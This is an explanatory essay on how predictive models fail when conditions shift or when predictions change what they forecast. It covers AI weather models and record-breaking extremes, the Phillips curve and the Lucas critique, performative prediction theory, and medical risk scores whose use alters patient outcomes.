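In April 2026, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues reported a much broader test in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They compared HRES with the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on every record broken over land outside Antarctica in 2020. They defined a record separately for each grid cell and calendar month, as the most extreme value in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Many of these belong to the same events, because one heatwave breaks records in many neighbouring cells.

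Across all cases, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times (the time from the start of a forecast to the moment it predicts), and all three AI models predicted wind more accurately. For record-breaking events alone, HRES was more accurate at almost every lead time for heat, cold and wind. The AI models forecast too few records, and their temperature forecasts were too low for hot records and too high for cold ones. These errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken, as if each forecast had a soft cap near the old record. Results for 2018 were similar. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation, and recommended that weather services keep running physics-based models alongside them.

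A local record is an easier test than a storm stronger than any in the training data. A temperature that breaks the March record in one cell may be ordinary in April, or in March a few hundred kilometres away, and the cyclone experiment suggests that examples from elsewhere can help. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rain in 2024 well. The GraphCast version they tested on 2020 had 2018 and 2019 in its training data, so some of the "records" may not have been new to the model even locally.

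### Four ways to forecast the same day

The three AI models each forecast a single value. GraphCast is trained to minimise squared error, so its forecast estimates the average of the possible outcomes. Pangu-Weather and FuXi are trained to minimise absolute error, so their forecasts estimate the median, the middle of the possible outcomes. How such a forecast should look on record days depends on how it is scored.

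Suppose that the best available information leaves five equally likely highs for tomorrow: 34, 36, 38, 40 and 42°C. The record is 39°C. A forecast can be a single number or a set of probabilities. To score either on its treatment of records, researchers use the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score:

∫ [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz, for z from the record upwards

F(z) is the forecast probability that the high is at most z, and 1(y ≤ z) equals 1 if the actual high y is at most z and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. Every day is scored, whether or not the record is broken. When the record is broken, the score penalises a forecast that gave too little probability to temperatures that high. When it isn't, the score penalises any probability above the record. The table gives average scores over many days.

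| Forecast | Squared error, all days | Squared error, record days only | Threshold-weighted score, all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38, the average (and also the median) | 8 | 10 | 0.80 |
| One of the five values, picked at random | 16 | 18 | 1.12 |
| Always 41 | 17 | 1 | 1.60 |
| A probability of 20% for each value | – | – | 0.56 |

The average is the best single forecast over all days, but it is 3 degrees too low on average on record days and 4 degrees too low on days above 41°C. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that even an ideal forecast of the average is too low on days selected for being extreme, and that raising the threshold for "extreme" never reduces the shortfall if the forecast uses the same information. The growing errors that Zhang and colleagues found are therefore not by themselves evidence of a cap.

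The constant forecast of 41 has the lowest error on record days but the highest over all days. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Scoring only the extreme events that occurred favors exaggerated forecasts, because it leaves out false alarms.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that a comparison with HRES is unfair for a related reason. HRES forecasts one physically possible course of the weather rather than an average, so it can reach extreme values that an average smooths away. This explains why the AI models forecast too few records, since a forecast of 38 never exceeds 39. But it doesn't explain why HRES had smaller errors on record days. In the example, a single run picked at random is also 3 degrees too low on average on those days, and its expected squared error is larger than that of the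 average forecast. HRES must have had some other advantage, such as better information, a tendency to forecast temperatures that are too high, or an easier standard of comparison.

To account for this dilemma, Zhang and colleagues compared HRES with a version of GraphCast on cases that both had forecast to be records, whether or not a record occurred. HRES still did better. It also did better when they counted false alarms as well as misses.

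In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (June 2026) compared how much information about extremes each forecast contains, regardless of its errors of scale. They converted every single-value forecast into a probability distribution based on what had happened after similar forecasts from the same model at the same place, requiring only that a higher forecast never lead to a lower distribution. They then applied the threshold-weighted score to all days in 2020. GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of monthly record and lead time they considered.

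This score measures potential, because Biegert and colleagues fitted the conversion to the same year that they scored. A forecaster could not have used the conversion to predict records, because distributions fitted to earlier years contain only values that have already occurred and so give a new record a probability of zero. Biegert and colleagues also report a parallel study of 2022 in which all the models started from the same data and were scored against the same reference. In that study, HRES did best at short lead times even by the potential score, but it did not consistently do best at longer ones.

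### Two versions of what happened

No instrument measures the average temperature of a grid cell, so researchers compare forecasts with a reconstruction, usually either ERA5, which the AI models were trained on, or the HRES analysis, which is the starting state of each new HRES forecast. Both are proxies for the actual weather, but ERA5 resembles the AI models' forecasts, and the HRES analysis resembles the HRES forecasts.

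The records in ERA5 and the HRES analysis are surprisingly different. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues applied the same thresholds to both and counted 622,799 heat records over land in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES analysis. Only 317,268 were in both.

Zhang and colleagues mainly checked the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against its own analysis, which is standard practice. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 test on a coarser grid, varying only the reference data. The table gives the typical (root mean square) error of forecasts made two days ahead, for cases that were records in ERA5.

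| Record | HRES, judged by ERA5 | AI models, judged by ERA5 | HRES, judged by its analysis | AI models, judged by the HRES analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (°C) | 2.27 | 1.42–1.48 | 0.87 | 1.40–1.49 |
| Cold (°C) | 2.51 | 1.91–2.26 | 1.25 | 1.69–1.70 |
| Wind (m/s) | 1.35 | 1.50–1.60 | 1.16 | 1.43–1.53 |

For temperature, whether HRES or the AI models have the smaller error depends entirely on the reference used to score them. The ranking also reverses when all cases are scored, so the reversal has little to do with extremes. For heat, it persists even when the comparison is limited to records that both HRES and an AI model had forecast. Zhang and colleagues made this kind of comparison using the HRES analysis as the reference, so they could not have seen the reversal. For wind, HRES had the smaller error on observed records with either reference.

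### Heat

The fairest comparison is between forecasts of the same type. ECMWF also runs an ensemble of 50 physics-based forecasts from slightly different starting states, and the share of them that break a record is the estimated probability of a record. Newer AI models also produce ensembles, but Zhang and colleagues expected these models to have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same past weather.

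Wessel and colleagues tested two AI weather models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, on forecasts of record heat over land in 2022. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome (1 if it occurred, 0 if not). Measured against the HRES analysis, WeatherNext 2's score three days ahead was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than all 50 physics-based forecasts, while 9% to 17% were hotter than all of WeatherNext 2's forecasts. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature exceeded every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, even 12 hours ahead.

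A simple statistical correction, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, closed part of this gap. It reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to between 9% and 16%, but it improved the ensemble's Brier score by only 14%, which still left the ensemble behind both AI models.

These results also depend on the reference dataset. When judged by ERA5, the physics-based ensemble had a better Brier score than either AI model at 72 hours and a worse one at 84 hours. An older version of WeatherGen, trained only on ERA5, showed the opposite pattern in 2020. It beat the physics-based ensemble when judged by ERA5 and lost when judged by the HRES analysis. To resolve this, Wessel and colleagues compared the forecasts with temperatures measured at 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics-based ensemble by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and WeatherGen by 7% and 16%. ERA5 and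 the HRES analysis both use station data, so the stations are not a fully independent check, but neither AI model trained on them directly.

Van Velthoven and colleagues also found an advantage for heat in 2022 when they evaluated four AI ensembles against ERA5. The threshold-weighted score improved by 18% to 34% two days ahead and by 2% to 10% ten days ahead. They then raised the threshold above the old record by a margin measured in standard deviations of the local monthly maximum. With a margin of two standard deviations, the two-day improvement grew to between 55% and 62%.

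That figure needs cautious interpretation because only 28 cases exceeded the higher threshold, and some of them probably belonged to the same heatwave. The physics-based ensemble had also forecast such extremes about eight times as often as ERA5 recorded them, so much of the AI models' advantage came from fewer false alarms. Even at the old record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from cases in which no record was broken. Avoiding false alarms is a real skill, but a different one from predicting unprecedented temperatures. When Van Velthoven and colleagues switched to the HRES analysis, the three AI ensembles trained only on ERA5 mostly did worse than the physics-based one at the old record, though they generally did better beyond it.

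The best AI ensembles now forecast local heat records better than ECMWF's ensemble, and the station data are the strongest evidence for this. However, both studies cover only 2022. Results for individual events are mixed. In slides from May 2026, Zhang and colleagues note that AI models did worse than HRES on the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave but forecast a North American winter storm that year well.

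### Cold

For cold records, the AI ensembles had an even larger advantage at short range. Van Velthoven and colleagues report improvements of 34% to 41% two days ahead and 9% to 17% ten days ahead, measured against ERA5. The gains for the deepest cold records, unlike those for heat, came from better forecasts of records that did occur. In cases more than two standard deviations beyond the old record, WeatherNext 2's average threshold-weighted score two days ahead was 0.38°C, compared with 0.74°C for the physics-based ensemble.

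When the HRES analysis was the reference, two of the four AI ensembles kept their advantage at every lead time and margin, while the other two lost it at some. Wessel and colleagues did not examine cold, so the evidence for AI ensembles on cold comes from one study of one year, with 203 cases beyond two standard deviations.

### Wind

The original finding holds up best for wind. On the wind records set in 2020, HRES had smaller errors than all three single-value AI models, regardless of which reconstruction was used to select the records and which was used to measure the errors.

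The forecaster's dilemma may account for part of this, because scoring only observed records favours models that exaggerate. Two days ahead, HRES forecast 4,438 wind records and the AI models forecast between 1,096 and 1,344, while ERA5 contained 2,676. Judged by ERA5, HRES forecast too many records and the AI models too few. When both HRES and an AI model forecast a record, the AI model had the smaller error against ERA5. But the HRES analysis contained 5,096 wind records, more than HRES forecast, so by that standard HRES did not exaggerate.

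In 2022, three of the four AI ensembles improved on the physics-based ensemble by 16% to 19% two days ahead, measured against ERA5. The fourth, GenCast-mini, a small version of the model behind WeatherGen, was 29% worse. Ten days ahead and two standard deviations beyond the record, only one of the four still clearly beat the physics-based ensemble. These tests used grid cells of 1.5 degrees, more than 150 km across at the equator, and did not cover gusts, so they are weak evidence of how well the models forecast the winds that damage buildings.

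### Tropical cyclones

How well AI models forecast cyclones depends on whether they are predicting a storm's path or its strength. Chalumeau and colleagues compared AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 178 storms of at least Category 1. For each storm, they converted the ensemble members' forecast positions into a probability map and checked the probability at the storm's actual position. In 2025, WeatherNext 2 did better than the physics-based ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms with enough data, and WeatherGen did better on 78%. From 2021 to 2023, the earlier AI models had a smaller lead, doing better on 58% and 68% of storms.

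In 2025 both AI models still underestimated cyclones' peak winds at short and medium lead times, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the HRES analysis on average. One possible reason is that the AI models' training target, ERA5, itself underestimates these winds, so a network that reproduces it perfectly will too. Both models had additional training on HRES analyses, but their storms remained closer in strength to those in ERA5.

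The AI models reproduced how wind and pressure vary together. The rank correlation between a storm's highest wind and lowest pressure was −0.83 for WeatherNext 2 and −0.84 for WeatherGen, compared with −0.88 in the HRES analysis. This test is less strict than the balance-of-forces test that FourCastNet failed, because rank correlation does not measure the absolute values or the structure of the storm around its centre.

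Chalumeau and colleagues started from storms that had actually formed, so they couldn't measure how often the models predict cyclones that never form. They also didn't remove any storms from the training data. Sun and colleagues' experiment therefore remains the most direct evidence of how AI models handle cyclones stronger than any in their training data. None of the three studies of AI ensembles repeated it with a newer model.

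## The Phillips curve: a statistical relation that changed when policy relied on it

The atmosphere does not react to weather forecasts, but people do react to economic policy. The Phillips curve is the best-known correlation to have failed for this reason. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips compared wage growth and unemployment in the United Kingdom from 1861 to 1913, and found that wages rose faster when unemployment was low. As King (2008), in *The Phillips Curve and U.S. Macroeconomic Policy*, describes, Phillips averaged the data over business cycles and fitted a curve to six averages:

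wage growth = −0.9 + 9.638 × (unemployment)^−1.394

Both quantities are in per cent. By this formula, wages rise by about 2.8% a year when unemployment is 2%, and stop rising when it is about 5.5%.

Phillips then checked the curve against later years, a form of external validation, and judged 1948 to 1957 broadly consistent with it. But the original data came from the gold standard years. The gold standard limited how far prices could rise or fall, so the data contained no example of lasting high inflation.

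### The trade-off in the models of the 1960s

In 1960 Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow drew a similar curve for price inflation in the United States. They estimated that stable prices would require unemployment of 5% to 6%, and that unemployment of 3% would mean inflation of 4% to 5% a year. They called these options a menu, but warned that it applied only to the next few years and that changing expectations could shift the curve.

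By about 1970, three prominent forecasting models included a long-run trade-off between unemployment and inflation. Two of them were those of the US government and its central bank, the Federal Reserve. King reports that, on average, lowering unemployment from 6% to 3.5% in these models raised inflation from about 1% to 4.5%. This was similar to what had happened between 1963 and 1968, when unemployment fell from 5.5% to 3.5% and inflation rose from 1.5% to nearly 4%.

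Then the relation broke down. Inflation and unemployment rose together in the recession of 1969–70, and again, more sharply, in the recession of 1973–75, when inflation passed 10%. *The History of the Phillips Curve* (2011) describes their correlation in the 1970s as positive. Robert Lucas and Thomas Sargent (1978), in *After Keynesian Macroeconomics*, point out that, according to the models, the decade's inflationary policies should have produced the lowest average unemployment since the 1940s, but they produced the highest since the 1930s.

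It is less clear how far policymakers relied on the curve. Lucas and Sargent say that many economists used the models to argue for deliberate inflation, but concede that policy was too erratic to have followed such advice. The government's economic report of 1969 attributed rising inflation to a spiral of wages and prices. Policy did become more inflationary, however, whether or not anyone had chosen to accept higher inflation in exchange for lower unemployment.

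### Expectations catch up

Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had predicted in the late 1960s that the relation would break down. In Friedman's account, when a central bank makes the money supply grow faster, people buy more and firms offer higher wages to attract workers. Workers who don't yet realise that prices are also rising think their wages will buy more, so more of them take jobs. Once workers expect the inflation, the effect on employment disappears.

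A simple version of this theory is

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose everyone expects inflation of 2%. An economist fits a line to data from this period and finds that unemployment equals 7 − 0.5 × inflation. The line fits the data very well and implies that raising inflation from 2% to 6% will lower unemployment from 6% to 4%. At first it does. But when people come to expect 6% inflation, unemployment returns to 6%, and inflation remains higher than before.

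The table assumes that each year people adjust their inflation expectations by half the difference between the inflation they expected and the inflation they got. One government holds inflation at 6%, and another does whatever is necessary to keep unemployment at 4%.

| Year | Inflation held at 6%: expected inflation | Inflation held at 6%: unemployment | Unemployment held at 4%: expected inflation | Unemployment held at 4%: inflation needed |
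|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4% | 2% | 6% |
| 2 | 4% | 5% | 4% | 8% |
| 3 | 5% | 5.5% | 6% | 10% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 5.75% | 8% | 12% |

In year 5 the second government's citizens expect inflation of 10%. If the government now cuts inflation to 6%, unemployment rises to 8%. Both inflation and unemployment are then higher than at the start, as in the 1970s, although the equation has not changed.

### Lucas's argument

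Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), turned this failure into a general argument, now called the Lucas critique:

1. The equations of an economic model describe people's decisions, such as how much to spend, invest or produce.
2. People make the decisions that suit them best, given what they expect to happen to prices, incomes and taxes.
3. The best decision depends on how those quantities behave over time, and policy affects how they behave.
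4. A change in policy therefore changes how people decide, and so changes the coefficients that describe their decisions.

The argument doesn't depend on any error in the fitting, because the coefficients may be exactly right for the old policy.

Lucas accepted that the models were good at short-term forecasting. Forecasters kept them accurate by adjusting them for recent errors, much as delayed official counts can correct flu estimates. But such adjustments contain no information about the effects of a policy that nobody has tried.

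The slope of the trade-off can change as well as its position. In Lucas's own model, sellers see the price of their own product before they know the general price level, and produce more if they think their product has become relatively more valuable. The share of an unexpected price rise that they attribute to their own market is

θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

where τ² is the variance of price changes specific to one market and σ² is the variance of the general price level around its expected value. If the two variances are equal, θ is one half. If policy makes inflation more erratic and σ² triples, θ falls to one quarter, and the same surprise raises output by only half as much.

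Lucas also explained why standard tests had seemed to refute Friedman and Phelps. Economists had used the fitted models to simulate permanent inflation and found a lasting effect on unemployment. Suppose that in the worked example inflation tends to fade, and people have learned to expect 60% of last year's inflation plus a constant. The fitted coefficients then imply that each point of permanent inflation lowers unemployment permanently by 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2 points. But people would notice that inflation no longer fades and come to expect all of it, so the long-run effect would be zero.

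As a remedy, Lucas proposed estimating how the coefficients depend on the policy. He thought this was possible only when policy follows stable rules that people understand, and concluded that policymakers must announce their plans if they want to predict how citizens will respond.

### How large is the effect?

The argument shows that coefficients can change, but not by how much. Lucas worked out one example, a tax credit that lowers the cost of new equipment. The standard forecast treated every such credit as permanent. If the credit is typically available for one year and then absent for five, firms hurry to invest while it lasts. Lucas calculated that its effect would then be about 4.5 times the standard forecast. His theoretical model assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and he expected more realistic delays to lower the figure somewhat.

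Many economists who worked with the existing Keynesian models replied that the effect was small in practice. According to a history of the debate co-written by Francesco Sergi, they argued that their models' parameters had stayed stable through the 1970s and that supply shocks were a simpler explanation. More expensive oil, for example, can raise both prices and unemployment even if expectations play no part. Lucas and Sargent disagreed about the parameters and claimed that formal tests always found major shifts.

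Oil prices can't explain why inflation and unemployment rose together in 1969–70, because the oil shock didn't come until late 1973, although the delays built into the older models might account for a brief period when both rose. The early 1980s provide better evidence. King reports that when the Federal Reserve brought inflation down, unemployment rose substantially, but by less than the consensus had predicted. In the worked example, cutting inflation from 6% to 2% raises unemployment to 8% if people still expect 6%, and has no effect on unemployment if they expect the cut. The actual result was between these two cases, which suggests that expectations adjusted, but not immediately.

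### Models with mechanisms can be wrong too

*Gears vs Behavior*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the Phillips curve to argue for models that describe a system's inner workings. Suppose somebody throws a switch that disconnects the gears in a gearbox. A model fitted only to how the crank and wheel turn will fail, but a person who has looked inside can work out what the switch does.

Phillips's curve was a correlation without a mechanism, but the large models of the 1960s did contain mechanisms. They had separate equations for spending, investment and wages, and Lucas and Sargent acknowledge that economists had derived many of these from theories of people acting in their own interest. The models failed partly because they treated expectations wrongly, typically representing them as a fixed weighted average of past values.

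The models that Lucas and Sargent proposed as replacements also had problems. In 1978 they described the best of these as prototypes. Uneasy Money's *Robert Lucas and Real Business-Cycle Theory* (2022) says that their optimism was disappointed. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, reports a finding by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that Lucas and Sargent's method for evaluating policies is itself open to the Lucas critique. In outline, the problem is that people who form sensible expectations would also expect the government to change its rules from time to time.

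The narrower claim, that there is no long-run trade-off between inflation and unemployment, fared better. By 1996 the Federal Reserve had built a large model without a long-run trade-off, although many of its policymakers still believed in a short-run one.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of this kind of feedback for machine learning in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that founded the field. It leaves open why people respond. Each model, with parameters θ, produces its own data distribution D(θ) when somebody puts it to use. In causal terms, D(θ) is the distribution after an intervention that sets the model to θ. The quantity that matters to the user is the performative risk, the model's average loss on the data that it brings about:

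PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on D(θ)

A model is *stable* if no other model does better on the data that the deployed model produces. It is *optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. Only the second definition takes into account how the data would change if another model were deployed instead.

The paper's example is a biased coin, but with suitable numbers it also describes a video site. If the site doesn't intervene, 70% of fans and 30% of other visitors watch a certain clip. The site promotes or hides the clip based on its prediction. For every 10 percentage points the prediction is above 50%, the share of visitors who watch rises by 2 points, and for every 10 points below 50%, it falls by 2 points. The table shows the figures for fans. The figures for other visitors are symmetric around 50%, with the same error.

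| Model | Prediction | Share who watch | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before deployment | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The stable model's predictions come true. The optimal model's predictions are exaggerated, but they have the smallest error because the exaggeration makes visitors' behaviour more uniform and so easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two ways of achieving a low error "learning" and "steering". A platform's predictions may therefore be accurate because it has changed its users' behaviour rather than understood it.

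### When retraining settles down

The usual response to distribution shift is to retrain the model on new data. On the video site this works quickly. The prediction for fans moves from 70% to 74%, then to 74.8%, and approaches 75%.

Perdomo and colleagues prove when this happens in general. Three numbers matter: ε limits how far the data move when the model's parameters change, β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data move, and γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. If

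ε < γ/β

then repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. The proof assumes unlimited data in each round. Without any one of the conditions, retraining can fail to converge.

Retraining a traffic forecast can fail when drivers respond to the forecast. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast chance of a jam is at least one half, and crowd onto it otherwise. A forecast of 1 empties the road, so retraining changes the forecast to 0, which fills the road. Retraining then changes the forecast back to 1, and the cycle repeats, with every forecast completely wrong. A constant forecast of one half would have a squared error of 0.25 instead of 1, but retraining never produces it.

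The theorem also assumes that a given model produces the same data every time somebody deploys it. The worked example doesn't meet this assumption, because expectations about inflation depend on past inflation. Suppose a government re-estimates the position of the Phillips curve after each year and then picks the inflation rate that should bring unemployment to 4%. If expectations adjust as slowly as before, the government chooses inflation rates of 6%, 6%, 8%, 9% and then 10.5%. Inflation keeps rising, and after the first year unemployment never returns to 4%.

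### Converging on a bad model

Retraining can converge to a poor model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together if the model's influence on the data is weak enough. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that this guarantee can be too loose to be useful, with an example in which the only stable model is also the worst one.

In one version of their example, a model has a single parameter θ between −1 and 1. Deploying it produces data with the value z = 0.75θ, and its loss is θ²/2 − θz. (The loss can be negative, and lower is better.) Substituting for z gives a performative risk of −0.25θ², so the best choices are −1 and 1, and the worst is 0. Each retraining sets θ to the current value of z, which minimises the loss on the current data. Starting from 1, θ moves to 0.75, then to 0.56, and converges to 0. The convergence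 condition holds because ε is 0.75, which is less than γ/β, which is 1.

Each new model performs better than the old one on current data, but once in use it performs worse than the old one did. An analyst who compared models only on current data would approve every update. At the end, the analyst would find no reason in the data to change the model again, which is why Miller and colleagues compare stable models to echo chambers.

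To avoid this trap, the modeller has to anticipate how people will respond to the model. Miller and colleagues propose estimating how the data depend on the deployed model, then choosing the model that does best according to that estimate. Lucas asked economists to do something similar, and in both cases the estimate of people's response may be wrong.

### Learning the effect of predictions from data

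Estimating the response means separating the effect of a prediction from the effect of the facts it is based on. Suppose a bank charges higher interest to applicants whom its model rates as risky, and many of them default. The bank may not be able to tell from past records how many would have defaulted at a lower interest rate. Medical risk scores that influence treatment raise the same problem.

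Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, ask when the records can answer this. They consider cases in which a prediction Ŷ affects the outcome Y but not the inputs X, and the quantity to estimate is

E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

the average outcome for people with inputs x if someone sets their prediction to ŷ. They prove that if a fixed formula computes the prediction from the inputs, data collected under that formula cannot in general identify this quantity. Everyone with the same inputs received the same prediction, so no one can see what another prediction would have done.

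They find three exceptions, all of which require the bank to have recorded its predictions:

- The predictions include some randomness, so similar people receive different ones. This is the most reliable basis, but a lender may be unable or unwilling to set interest rates partly at random.
- The predictor is more complex than the direct relation between inputs and outcome. If income affects default in a straight line but the prediction is a curved function of income, any matching curve in the default rate must come from the prediction. This works only if the assumption of a straight line is right.
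- The predictions fall into classes, such as "approve" and "reject". People just above and just below the cut-off are nearly alike, so a jump in outcomes there reveals the effect. Further from the cut-off, the method requires the effects of inputs and predictions simply to add up.

In experiments on census data with simulated feedback, models that received the recorded prediction as an extra input transferred well to a new predictor in each of these three cases. In other cases, the extra input made the results worse, because the fitted model attributed the whole outcome to the old prediction and became inaccurate when a different predictor replaced it. Adding predictions to the training data is therefore not a safe default.

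### Work in 2026

Recent papers disagree about whether a stable model is the right goal. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the field as a search for algorithms whose models do well on the distributions those models create. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects that this treats feedback as a technical problem to solve. It argues that feedback is a permanent condition of applied machine learning and requires continuous involvement by institutions. It cites research by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo on the Black–Scholes–Merton model, a formula for pricing stock options. The formula became more accurate because traders used it, so using a model can create a causal basis for its predictions as well as destroy one.

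*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) offers practitioners a simpler tool, a grid that rates a model by how strongly it can change its environment and how serious the changes would be. The grid could help an organisation decide where to look for feedback first, but using it requires judging the model's effect on its environment, which is hard to estimate.

Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study what happens when a model's predictions affect the people in its training sample, the wider population, or both. In the worst case, people in the sample act as predicted while the wider population acts against the predictions, so the model looks accurate on existing users but fails on new ones. They prove limits on how large this gap in accuracy can be, and find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. They illustrate the limits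 with data on predictions used to assign people to job training.

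## Medical risk scores used to decide who is treated

In the mid-1990s, researchers at several American institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals would then admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which is safer for them and cheaper. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount the project in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But the researchers decided the networks were too risky to use on patients.

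The warning came from a less accurate program that learned readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that other patients may not have reached care as quickly.

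The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The team knew several ways to correct it but could not find out what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also survive more often because doctors treat them aggressively, and a hospital that relied on a network might then send them home. Logistic regression had made the asthma error too, but the team could see the single weight responsible and change it.

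Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the data sets, with 14,199 patients, of whom 11% had died. They fitted a model that adds up a separate curve for each input and a few surfaces for pairs of inputs:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A plot of each f shows a doctor how it raises or lowers the estimated risk. The model had an AUC of 0.857, slightly above the 0.846 of a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees and is hard to interpret. The model again learned the asthma pattern. It also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, a pattern nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care.

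They suggest deleting such a curve or redrawing it by hand. Deleting the asthma curve gives an asthmatic patient the same estimate as a similar patient without asthma, which is probably still too low. A doctor who redraws it has to judge how dangerous untreated pneumonia is for people with asthma, because the data don't show this. Retraining the model without the asthma input may not help either, since the model could rely on related inputs, such as wheezing, instead.

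The original model was sound as a forecast. In the slides for *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls it correct for actuarial use and a good model for health insurers. An insurer wants to know how many asthmatic patients will die under current care, which includes intensive care. If a hospital used the same forecast to decide whom to send home, it would take away the care that had made the forecast accurate.

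### The risk of dying and the benefit of treatment

A model fitted to hospital records estimates P(death | x), the death rate among past patients with characteristics x, given whatever treatment their doctors chose. To decide whether to admit a patient, a doctor needs a different quantity:

P(death | x, do(send home)) − P(death | x, do(admit))

This is the effect of admission, the number of deaths it prevents per patient. The two quantities can rank patients in opposite orders, as these invented figures show:

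| Patients | Deaths per 100 with usual care | Deaths per 100 if sent home | Deaths prevented by usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 6 | 25 | 19 |
| Without asthma | 11 | 13 | 2 |

The records contain only the first column of figures. A hospital that relied on those figures would send the asthmatic patients home first, although they benefit most from admission.

Sometimes no analysis of the records can reveal how patients would fare without the treatment they received. If every asthmatic patient went to intensive care, there are no data on how asthmatic patients do without it. The bank in the previous section had the same problem when a fixed formula set every applicant's interest rate.

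If doctors treated similar patients differently, an estimate is possible, but a simple comparison can mislead because sicker patients tend to get more care. Suppose that 200 patients, half of them severely ill, went either to intensive care or to an ordinary ward:

| Illness | Died in intensive care | Died on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 32 of 80 | 12 of 20 |
| Mild | 1 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
| All | 33 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

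Intensive care lowers the death rate from 60% to 40% among the severely ill and from 10% to 5% among the mildly ill, although it looks dangerous when the two groups are combined. One way to correct the combined comparison is to weight each patient by 1 divided by the chance that someone equally ill received the same care. Of the severely ill, 80% went to intensive care, so each of those patients counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times. Of the mildly ill, 20% went there, so each of those patients counts 5 times. The weighted death rate is then 22.5% for intensive care and 35% for the ward, the rates to expect if all 200 patients had gone to one or the other.

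*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) lists this weighting among the methods for "prediction under intervention", or estimating a patient's outcome under a stated treatment. Data from randomised trials are best for this. Weighting ordinary records works only if they include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' survival. If nobody had recorded severity in the example, the analyst would have only the misleading bottom row.

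### A score that gains accuracy as more patients die

The asthma rule looked wrong to anyone who knew medicine. If a hospital had acted on it, asthmatic patients would have died at home and the hospital would have seen the forecasts fail. A score can also do harm while its forecasts appear to improve. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) work out when this happens in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*.

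In one hypothetical example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour was growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation than slow-growing ones, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it would have helped, and the centre continues to treat patients who don't benefit.

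Suppose there are 100 patients in each group. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 50 with fast-growing tumours and 80 with slow-growing tumours survive. The score takes only two values, so its AUC is the average of the share of survivors it rated as good prospects and the share of those who died whom it rated as poor prospects.

(80/130 + 50/70) / 2 = 0.66

The centre then stops treating the first group, and only 20 of them survive. Nothing changes for the second group.

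(80/100 + 80/100) / 2 = 0.80

The AUC has risen from 0.66 to 0.80, and 30 more people have died. The score had given all 30 a poor prognosis, so their deaths match its predictions and raise the AUC. A review committee that looked only at the AUC would conclude that the score worked better in practice than in development.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this is not a quirk of the numbers. If a treatment never lowers anyone's chance of survival and the hospital gives it only to patients with good predicted survival, the AUC cannot fall when the hospital starts using the score. This is true however accurate or inaccurate the score was beforehand. In their simulations, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1 without any extreme treatment effects.

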